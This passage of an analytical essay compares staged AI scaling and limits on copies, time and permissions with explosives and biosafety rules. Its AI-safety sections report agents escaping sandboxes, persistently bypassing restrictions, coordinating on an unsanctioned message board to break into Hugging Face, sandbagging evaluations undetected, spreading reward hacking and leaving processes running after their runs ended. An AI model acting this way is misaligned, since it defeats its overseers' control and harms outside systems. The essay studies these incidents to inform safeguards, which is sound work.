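Later attempts at forecasting have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the pattern completely. Snell and colleagues had more success in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, and the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have. In some cases this let them predict whether a model with up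 to four times the compute would have the ability without the extra training. Like the investigators who let T2's recipe overheat in sealed cells, they learned more from a small test by pushing it past normal conditions.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and capability because it comes after the training stage that the loss measures. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives several OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4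 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so developers tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress in between.

The choice of test also changes the shape of the curve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that three of its four capability measures sped up around the time developers began to use RL more heavily and let models reason at length. The fourth followed a straight line throughout. It gives a model only five attempts to write working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions.

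### Forecasting rare and dangerous behaviour

A behaviour that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in a test of a thousand. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a partial solution. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer, even if it never produced one. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they added requests. They extended that pattern to make forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, including requests for help with dangerous chemistry. Engineers use similar mathematics to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record.

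The method assumes that the model stays the same and that future requests resemble the tested ones. It is therefore useful for deciding how widely to release a finished model, but it does little to predict what the next model will do, or what an agent will do in a situation its testers did not anticipate.

OpenAI encountered such a case in 2026 with a model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use. Earlier models usually stopped when their sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. It once spent an hour finding a way past a restriction so that it could post its results publicly.

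Persistence alone can create a threshold. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has an independent 1% chance of success. A model that stops after three attempts gets through about 3% of the time, while one that makes 200 attempts gets through about 87%. A test that measured only single attempts would give both models the same score.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a task from beginning to end. When it recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The first step had been small enough for the company to notice the problem and go back, although earlier tests had not revealed it.

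### The steps that companies have set

Anthropic was among the first developers to write down a step size. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. Effective compute counts the calculations used in training and adjusts for better methods, so a technique that halves the calculations needed counts as a doubling of effective compute. The policy also required tests every three months, because better tools and further training can make a model more capable without a new pretraining run. In the invented example above, a fourfold increase from the third run would lower the loss from 0.60 to about 0.57.

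The second version, from October 2024, kept the factor of four but lengthened the other interval to six months' worth of such improvements. Since the third version, in February 2026, the policy has relied more on risk reports, due every three to six months, than on a fixed multiple of compute. Scheduled reports can cover improvements that a measure of compute would miss, but capability rises more between reports when progress speeds up. At the rates METR found for OpenAI, loss would have fallen by 0.011 in six months before February 2026 and by 0.078 in six months after it.

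Raw compute would be an even worse measure of step size. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that counted only calculations could have treated several large gains in capability as small steps.

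OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its steps on what a model can do, and defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability. The company may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level during development needs safeguards from then on, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This ties the precautions directly to the hazard, but the developer can learn that a model has reached a level only by testing it, and the model may already have the dangerous capability by then.

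Pachocki's proposal would add a limit based partly on loss, which developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Critics doubt that loss would remain a reliable measure once it was used as a rule. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a simple comparison of loss per token would mislead. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that developers could game the limit. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. The three writers would still accept loss as one measure among several.

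Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that developers might shift effort to RL, where Kaplan sees a greater risk of misalignment, as 凤凰网 reports. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These capabilities are closer to the hazards that worry people, but harder to measure than loss.

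### OpenAI's hold on its largest run

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was holding back its largest planned RL run, after a two-week pause in other RL training. This was something close to a laboratory hold point. The main reasons it gave were the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It said it would meanwhile use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

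The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements for the training environment, which had been put in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level.

The company also published some evidence about behaviour. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and added surrounding systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the July incident, attacked these systems in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never attacked them. That is a large improvement on a test closely modelled on a real failure.

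It is weaker evidence about the run that OpenAI had held back, which was for future versions of Astra. RL can change how a model behaves, so good results beforehand mainly show that the run had a good starting point. At an explosives site, the committee sets the pass mark before the tests begin. OpenAI described its requirements in general terms, and neither statement included a score that the smaller runs had to reach. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any result from those runs would have kept the large one on hold.

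### Possible warning signs during training

Capability scores are poor precursor signals. METR calls the trend in them a lagging metric, because researchers see a capability only once a model has it. A precursor signal would have to change before the model gains the capability, and OpenAI's investigation of the July incident found some candidates for such signals.

After the break-in, the company searched the records of past training runs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. During that run, the model increasingly probed parts of its computing environment that were outside the task, most often when a tool was missing or broken. One agent, for instance, had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no option for this. The agent searched its environment, found that it had far more control over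 the machine than anyone intended, and used that control to change the time. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in later attempts.

Agents also sent one another messages through channels that OpenAI had not provided for the purpose. The overall rate of this stayed roughly flat during training, so a safety team that tracked only that rate would have missed a sharp rise in more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share.

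In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for changes in a model's goals during training. They took checkpoints from different stages of one RL run of o3, without safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later checkpoints followed the grader more often. A model more focused on satisfying its grader has more reason to look for shortcuts to a high score, so this shift could be an early sign of the same problem.

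None of these signals yet works like 1/M, which nuclear experimenters use to forecast when an assembly will become critical.

| | 1/M | Probing during training | Siding with the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers had the reading | After each addition of material | After the incident | From tests on saved checkpoints |
| Reading at the danger point | Zero | Unknown | Unknown |
| Link to the danger | Physics of chain reactions | Rewards reinforce what scored well | The same, but less direct |
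| Can the object under test distort it? | No | Yes, if the model hides its actions | Yes, if the model recognises the test |

Timing is probably the easiest of these to fix. For models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, so its staff could follow the probing rate as a run progresses. The company says that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

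Finding the danger point would take much more work. Researchers could save checkpoints at several probing rates, put each in a realistic mock environment and record how often it broke out. If the breakout rate rose along a regular curve, they could record a forecast for the next checkpoint before testing it. They would need to repeat this across training runs and recipes, because a relationship found in one model may not hold in another. The signal would become useful for safety once such forecasts had come true often enough for developers to know how much error to allow for.

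AI experimenters would also have to avoid spoiling the measurement. If training penalised every action that the monitor flagged, the model might stop probing or learn to probe in ways that the monitor missed, and either would lower the reading. Experimenters who add nuclear material do not face this problem, because the material does not adapt to the neutron counter.

### Premises of the case for stepwise scaling

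The case for raising capability in steps depends on several premises. Each step must change the danger only a little, or a warning sign must come before any larger change. Tests between steps must detect the change, and their results must still apply when people use the model. The steps must also be small, and cheap enough that developers will take them one at a time.

The record of prediction loss gives the first premise some support, but nobody knows how to infer danger from loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody predicted which past abilities would appear at which level of loss. The rise in probing suggests that at least some dangerous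 behaviour builds up gradually. On present evidence, that behaviour is best seen as having a threshold, with warning signs that nobody has calibrated. Until those signs are calibrated, developers would be wise to prepare for each step as if it might cross the threshold, as explosives teams do with each larger charge.

Tests may fail to detect a change because models recognise them. METR's *Notes* describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the environment looked fake. This is a particular problem for staged scale-up, because a model could show its full ability in capability tests and its best behaviour in alignment tests, and so look both useful and safe. OpenAI also found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on evaluations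 without being caught.

That result shows what Astra can do under pressure, but not that it tends to do it. In ordinary tests, it broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Developers can also learn from a model's real work, where there is no test for it to recognise. OpenAI discovered the faults of its long-running model this way. But a model can cause harm during real work, so developers can safely collect this evidence only while the model's access is narrow enough to limit the damage.

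Test results can also go out of date. A model's weights stay fixed after training, but people give it new tools, new instructions and more time to think. In OpenAI's early experiments after the July incident, a model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with a commercial product's instructions and software. An equally large increase seems possible. Agents were also more likely to join the unauthorised message board when they had more room to reason. A pass therefore applies to a model together with its tools, instructions and time limits. AI developers could repeat their tests after a major change in tools, as explosives chemists do after a change in composition.

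The objection about size and cost has some merit. If a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a thousandfold increase takes only about five steps. Each large run is expensive, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Checkpoints make smaller steps possible because a developer, unlike a chemist studying a detonation, can stop partway through a run, test the saved model and continue from the same place.

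The remaining problem is that a developer who waits may fall behind others who carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its slowdown days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

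## Limits on quantity, and what counts as quantity in AI

Developers who can't predict which step will be dangerous can still limit the damage a dangerous step does. Explosives researchers do this by limiting quantity. The Los Alamos explosive described earlier can release 5.0 megajoules per kilogram, or about 500 joules from 100 milligrams and 50,000 from 10 grams. These limits hold whether a spark, a knock or an unknown reaction sets the material off, so a chemist can choose a shield strong enough for the worst accident without knowing how likely an accident is.

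Explosives workers extend the idea to people with the rule that a job should expose the fewest people, for the least time, to the least explosive it allows. A smaller charge produces a smaller blast, fewer people means fewer casualties, and less time makes it less likely that anyone is nearby when something goes wrong. Ten people who each spend eight hours beside a charge accumulate 80 person-hours of exposure, while two people who each spend one hour accumulate 2. If an accident is equally likely at any moment, the second arrangement cuts expected casualties by a factor of 40, whatever the accident rate.

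### The distance rule for explosives

The US military converts a quantity of explosive into a distance. The Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) sets minimum separations between a place where explosives might go off and the people, buildings or other explosives around it. Its basic formula is

D = K × W^(1/3).

D is the distance in feet, and W is the net explosive weight in pounds, which excludes fillers such as smoke and dye that don't add to the explosion. K is a factor that depends on how much risk planners will accept. They commonly use a K of about 40 for the blast distance to inhabited buildings, and lower values where they accept more risk.

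| Net explosive weight | Cube root | Distance at K = 40 | Distance at K = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pounds | 10 | 400 feet (122 metres) | 180 feet (55 metres) |
| 8,000 pounds | 20 | 800 feet (244 metres) | 360 feet (110 metres) |

Eight times as much explosive needs only twice the distance because a blast spreads through a volume. A sphere of twice the radius contains eight times as much air, so eight times the energy produces roughly the same pressure at its edge.

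Planners can also use the formula in reverse to set a quantity limit for a building. If the nearest house is 400 feet away, K = 40 allows 1,000 pounds. If it is 200 feet away, the limit falls to 125 pounds. Planners can therefore set the limit from the site's location, without knowing what might cause an accident there.

The regulation covers fragments, burning debris, heat and ground shock as well as blast, and whichever effect needs the greatest distance sets the separation. Fragments from a heavy metal casing can be dangerous well beyond the point where the blast has weakened, so 400 feet may be too little for 1,000 pounds.

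### When several charges count as one

An exploding charge can set off others nearby through its shock wave or fragments, an effect explosives engineers call sympathetic detonation. Suppose a depot holds eight stacks of 1,000 pounds each. If only one stack can explode, the blast distance at K = 40 is 400 feet. If the first explosion sets off the other seven stacks, the depot in effect contains a single charge of 8,000 pounds and needs 800 feet.

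The Department of Defense requires planners to add together the explosives in all the stacks by default. They may count only the stack that needs the greatest distance if test data show that an explosion in one stack won't spread to the others, or if barriers built to approved principles prevent it from spreading.

A delay between explosions also helps, but only if it is long enough to keep the blast waves from merging. For a building to the side of two equal stacks, the minimum delay under the regulation is 4 milliseconds times the cube root of one stack's weight in pounds. Two 1,000-pound stacks that explode less than 40 milliseconds apart therefore count as 2,000 pounds, and the required distance rises from 400 feet to about 504.

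A magazine's official quantity depends on its contents as well as its walls. One type of magazine has separate storage cells that can each hold up to 30,000 pounds. For most munitions, planners count one open cell and the loading dock. If the magazine contains munitions from the group most sensitive to sympathetic detonation, they have to add up every cell, which can raise the official quantity several-fold with no change to the building.

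### A spoken limit at Texas Tech

Texas Tech University had a quantity limit for explosives research, but its students didn't know what it was. The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* reports that the university joined a research programme on detecting explosives in 2008, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Its chemists made and studied new materials that might become security threats. The two professors in charge limited each synthesis to 100 milligrams. They told some of the students and assumed that senior students would tell the newer ones.

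None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", about 200 to 300 milligrams.

About a month before the accident, a fifth-year graduate student and a first-year student he was mentoring began making an energetic compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. The older student had worked on the project for about a year and had no formal training with such materials. Each hammer drop in the impact test used 15 to 20 milligrams, so a 100-milligram batch would cover only five or six drops and leave almost nothing for the heat tests. The students would have had to repeat the synthesis several times, and they worried that the batches might differ. They decided instead to make a single batch of about 10 grams, 100 times the 100-milligram limit. They did not consult the professors, and no written rule required them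 to.

The students had found that small amounts did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or a solvent. They assumed, without testing it, that wetting would protect a larger amount too. On 7 January 2010 the older student put about half of the batch in a mortar, added solvent and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He took off his goggles when he had finished, then came back without them to stir the compound once more, and it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. Nobody had weighed the batch, so its exact size is unknown.

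Ten grams is the Phase I limit in the Department of Energy's guidelines, so it is not an extraordinary amount for explosives research, though a committee has to approve the move to that phase. The Texas Tech students had good scientific reasons to want more material, and a written limit with a named person to contact might have led them to ask first. The agreements behind the research programme required prior approval of protocols for work with human subjects, laboratory animals and recombinant DNA, but not for work with energetic materials.

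After the accident, all the universities in the programme voluntarily stopped their work with energetic materials until independent experts could review their procedures. The stoppage lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere.

### The Tennessee explosion of 2025

On 10 October 2025 an explosion killed all 16 people in a building at Accurate Energetic Systems, an explosives manufacturer in McEwen, Tennessee. The building was within both of its limits, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems* (2026).

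| | Limit | Present that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 30,000 pounds | About 24,600 pounds |
| People | 40 employees and 10 people there temporarily | 16 |

The first explosion probably happened on the ground floor, and its pressure wave probably set off other explosives in the building. About 23,000 pounds detonated or burned. The blast damaged nine other buildings and threw one of the kettles used to melt explosives more than 700 feet. It seriously injured an employee in a nearby vehicle, and six others reported injuries. In March 2026 the board had not yet established the cause of the first explosion.

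The company had based the 30,000-pound limit on the distance to other structures. Such a limit can protect people in neighbouring buildings, but not those inside the building itself. The rule of least exposure is stricter. The board quotes US Army guidance that a limit should be based on the amount "required for the operation", which may be far less than the site's location would allow.

Workers in the building melted explosives and poured them into tubes to make boosters, charges that help set off larger ones. The building also contained raw materials and finished boosters. Ten of the dead were operators, one of whom was repacking boosters from the previous day. The other six included a manager whose office was in the building, a shipping clerk, and a night-shift supervisor who was finishing a handover. The board has not said whether any of these people or materials should have been elsewhere,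 but managers who apply the rule of least exposure would have to ask that about each of them.

Weight is also a poor measure of how easily an accident can start. The board calculates that molten TNT can detonate from about the impact energy of a mobile phone dropped 2.5 feet, while solid TNT needs about that of a four-pound textbook dropped 3.5 feet. The building's weight limit was the same whether the TNT in its kettles was molten or solid.

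### The 10-litre threshold in biology

A quantity limit is weaker when the hazard can replicate. Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different sources, often inside bacteria that copy it as they multiply. US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines put large-volume experiments in a separate category, which the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) describes as experiments with more than 10 litres of culture.

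Older versions of the NIH guidelines allow researchers to exceed 10 litres, but under different conditions. Under *Appendix C. Exemptions*, large-scale experiments lose an exemption that smaller ones can have. *Appendix G. Physical Containment* replaces the ordinary laboratory containment rules with a special set. *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels* divides large-scale work into four levels by degree of hazard.

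Extra review makes sense for large vessels, because they can spill more and expose more people at once. But a small quantity won't stay small if the organism finds somewhere to grow. Bacteria that double every 30 minutes can grow from the amount in one millilitre of culture to more than the amount in 10 litres in seven hours (fourteen doublings).

The same arithmetic applies to an outbreak. If each infected person infects two others, an accident that infects one person instead of eight delays the outbreak by three rounds of infection. The delay helps if health officials use it to find and isolate cases, but if nobody acts, the outbreak reaches the same size slightly later. By contrast, cutting the quantity of explosives in a stack by a factor of eight permanently halves the distance at which its blast is dangerous.

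The NIH rules partly reflect this. They deny an exemption to large cultures, and also to DNA from organisms in the two highest risk groups, even when the volume is tiny.

### Training compute

A limit on the weight of explosives caps the damage they can do. A limit on some quantity in an AI experiment would do the same only if it capped the damage even when the model behaved as badly as it could. A quantity that only tends to rise with the danger may still be useful, but it has to be used differently.

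Training compute is easy to count, and developers can estimate it before a run begins, but it only correlates with harm. Earlier evidence on Claude models suggests that better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute or less. A limit on training compute also does not restrict how many copies of the finished model people run or what they connect it to.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the problem with limits based on model scale. OpenAI describes the internal research model behind most of the activity as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares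 can't show how much more prone to misbehaviour the research model was without the number of agents launched on each model. Still, a limit on scale set just above GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have let the research model through.

A compute threshold is better suited to triggering a review, as the 10-litre threshold does in biology. Developers can easily check in advance whether they will cross it. If they do, reviewers would have to examine the model itself.

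### Copies, and contact between them

The number of copies looks more like the weight of a material, since fewer agents can usually do less. It also affects the chance that something goes wrong. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in its sandbox. In a test with 100 agents, probably none will find one, but in a test with 20,000, two will on average. Only those two can use the flaw if the agents are isolated from each other, but if the agents can communicate, the two may share it with all the rest.

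OpenAI's tests in July 2026 involved tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, like separate stacks of explosives. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. The isolation had a gap because agents could post on the board with only the permissions they needed to install software packages.

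METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A group's capability is therefore not a simple sum, unlike the weight of several stacks.

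Experiments can separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of contact between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code tailored to the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report that the task was impossible. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

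In the largest of these experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

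Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. When agents could not see their teammates' work, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. The larger teams were noticeably less honest only when members could see one another's cheating.

The experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw are stronger evidence than the comparison between 44% and 2%, because neighbouring agents in that comparison might have cheated for some shared reason. Showing GPT-4.1 one cheat by a teammate, marked as accepted, raised its cheating from 9% to 86%. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

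The effect also depended heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Gaming one bad test is far less serious than breaking into another company. The experiments therefore can't establish a safe number of agents, but they give developers good reason to count agents that can see one another's work as a single group.

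### Running time

Limiting an agent's running time gives it fewer chances to try something dangerous. OpenAI varied how much the agents in its July tests could reason, in some cases allowing far more than its products do. Agents that could reason more joined the message board more often, which OpenAI attributes to the extra time they had to probe their sandbox and find the board.

Task difficulty mattered too. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. A time limit would therefore probably help most with tasks that an agent cannot finish honestly. Testers could also remove such tasks, or reward agents for reporting them.

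Stopping agents can reduce the activity. In the early hours of 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them. Activity had already fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

A limit on each run does not limit the total work done across runs. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Other agents set up automatic processes that would send information back to the board after the agents had stopped. For a time limit to work, testers would also have to remove whatever an agent had left behind, including messages, files and running programs.

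Vaid found evidence that a fresh start can reduce cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 7.

The time limit also has to be short compared with the time the harm takes. The agents at Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one part of its systems to having administrator-level access in several, so a limit of one day per run would have left them enough time.

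### Tools and permissions

Permissions are the closest AI equivalent to the weight of an explosive, because they can limit what an agent can do without anyone having to predict its behaviour. If a payment account has a $20 spending limit, an agent with no other way to pay can't spend $21, however clever or badly behaved it is. Similarly, an agent with access only to a copy of a database can't damage the original.

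These limits depend on a complete list of what the agent can reach. In July the agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package server that had it, and some exploited flaws in that server to get onto the internet. They then found working credentials that people had left exposed on public websites. OpenAI had not granted this access, so a review of the official settings would have missed it.

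Explosives planners have a similar difficulty with rockets. A stored rocket that ignites may fly a long way, and the Department of Defense tells planners to disregard this range because separations that long would be impractical. The distance rule works for blast and fragments, which weaken or slow down as they travel. An agent that escapes its sandbox is more like the rocket, since it can keep going and may gain new powers on the way. Permissions therefore limit the harm only while the agent cannot add to them.

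### How to add up an AI experiment

The candidates differ in whether they put a ceiling on harm or only tend to rise with it.

| Candidate | Does it bound the harm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No, it only correlates with it | Training methods and later use can change the danger |
| Number of copies | Only if each copy's powers are limited | Copies can share discoveries and work together |
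| Running time | Only if harm is slow and nothing outlasts the run | Agents can pass on work or leave programs running |
| Tools and permissions | Yes, while the barriers hold | Agents may find access that nobody meant to give them |

The useful limits therefore combine several quantities. Suppose a developer wants to run 1,000 agents, each with permission to open 10 confidential records. If the agents work in 20 isolated groups of 50, and a flaw in one group cannot spread, the worst leak is 500 records. If the groups can reach one another, it is 10,000. The military's rule for stacks of explosives suggests that the developer should assume 10,000 until tests show that the groups are separate. Some of the testers should try to connect the groups.

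Neither figure holds if an agent can find a password that opens the whole database. If the database contains a million records and the agents' network can reach it, the cautious figure is a million. The developer could reduce that figure to 10,000 by copying only the necessary records to a separate machine and keeping the rest out of reach. That would probably improve safety more than halving the number of agents or the length of their runs.

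Tight limits restrict what researchers can learn, as they did at Texas Tech. A developer that never runs more than one agent at a time will not learn how groups behave, and Vaid could not have observed cheating spread through a network without building one. Researchers will sometimes have good reasons to ask for more copies, time or access. AI developers have an advantage in enforcing limits, because the software that starts agents can block the 1,001st until a named person approves it. That software also needs protection from the agents. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator control of one of the company's computing clusters, and agents with that much control might be able to raise their own limits.

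## Containment levels matched to the hazard

Limiting the quantity of a pathogen does little good if it can multiply, so biologists rely mainly on barriers. Barriers cost money and slow the work, and a laboratory would waste most of its effort if it handled baker's yeast like Ebola virus. So biologists match the barriers to the danger on a four-level scale. Anthropic borrowed the idea for AI models in 2023 and gave up much of it in February 2026.

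### How a laboratory chooses a biosafety level

Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups. Group 1 organisms don't normally make healthy adults ill. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and usually treatable. Organisms in groups 3 and 4 can cause serious or fatal disease. A treatment or vaccine may exist for group 3, but there is usually neither for group 4.

A biosafety level describes the practices, equipment and building used for the work. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* notes that the levels correlate with the risk groups but are not equivalent to them. HIV, for example, is in risk group 3, but hospital laboratories test patients' blood for it at level 2. Researchers who grow large or concentrated amounts of the virus work at level 3, because that procedure could expose someone to far more of it.

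The main American guide, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is an advisory manual that the CDC publishes with the NIH. According to its foreword, no single document can cover every combination of risk and precaution, so the manual's core principle is to assess the risks of each experiment.

The assessors first consider how easily the organism infects people, how it spreads, how ill it makes them and whether doctors can treat it. They judge this as if there were no precautions, so that good equipment doesn't make the organism look safer than it is. Then they consider the procedure, since needles can break the skin and some machines throw fine droplets into the air. They use both assessments to choose a containment level and any extra precautions. A biosafety specialist reviews the choice before work starts. Afterwards the laboratory keeps checking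 its staff's skills and its equipment, and repeats the assessment regularly.

### Barriers at levels 1 to 4

Primary barriers stand between the organism and the worker. They include gloves, suits, sealed containers and the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure whose airflow carries droplets away from the person using it. Secondary barriers protect everyone else if something gets past the primary ones. They are part of the building and include its doors, air supply, air filters and waste treatment.

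| Level | Work it suits | Main primary barriers | Main secondary barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-understood organisms that don't normally harm healthy adults | Coat, and gloves or eye protection as needed | A door and a sink |
| 2 | Organisms that cause human disease of moderate severity | Cabinet for work that may splash or make droplets | Restricted access; a way to decontaminate waste |
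| 3 | Organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Cabinet for all open work | Two self-closing doors; air flows inward and is not recirculated |
| 4 | Often fatal airborne infections with no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinet, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | Isolated zone; filtered air; shower on exit; decontamination of everything that leaves |

Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. The building changes most between levels 2 and 3, because infection may spread through the air at level 3. Staff also need more preparation there, and Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* specifies training with potentially lethal organisms and supervision by scientists competent in handling them.

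Two barriers can give much better protection than one if they fail independently. If a cabinet lets material through in 1 experiment in 1,000, and the building independently fails to stop it 1 time in 1,000, material escapes once in a million experiments. If a single fault also bypasses both barriers in 1 experiment in 10,000, escapes become about 100 times more common, and a better cabinet would make almost no difference.

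### Asilomar and the first NIH Guidelines

Biologists developed this approach partly for experiments whose dangers nobody knew. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain recombinant DNA research. Some scientists feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

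The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA had no evidence that the experiments had harmed anyone, but they couldn't prove that the experiments never would. They agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of each experiment, and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and judged a few too dangerous to do with the containment then available.

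The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate requirements for weakened laboratory strains that would struggle to survive outside the lab. It had to assign the levels largely by reasoning. For instance, it required stricter containment for DNA from primates than for DNA from cold-blooded animals, because primate DNA seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. Over the following years the experiments caused no known outbreak, and from 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules in stages.

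### The shared drain at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle in Surrey, in southern England, a few miles from a research site at Pirbright. The government's Institute for Animal Health studied the virus there, and a company, Merial, grew it to make vaccine. The disease rarely affects people but spreads very easily among farm animals, so British regulators required the highest level of containment for animal pathogens. The cattle were infected with a laboratory strain, from a 1967 outbreak, that both organisations had been using.

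The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, led the official investigation. It considered whether the virus had escaped through the air, on people or in waste, and concluded that the drains were the most likely route. The laboratories treated their waste water before discharging it, but this first treatment could leave some live virus. The water then ran through shared underground pipes to a final treatment plant. Investigators found cracked pipes, tree roots and unsealed manholes along the way.

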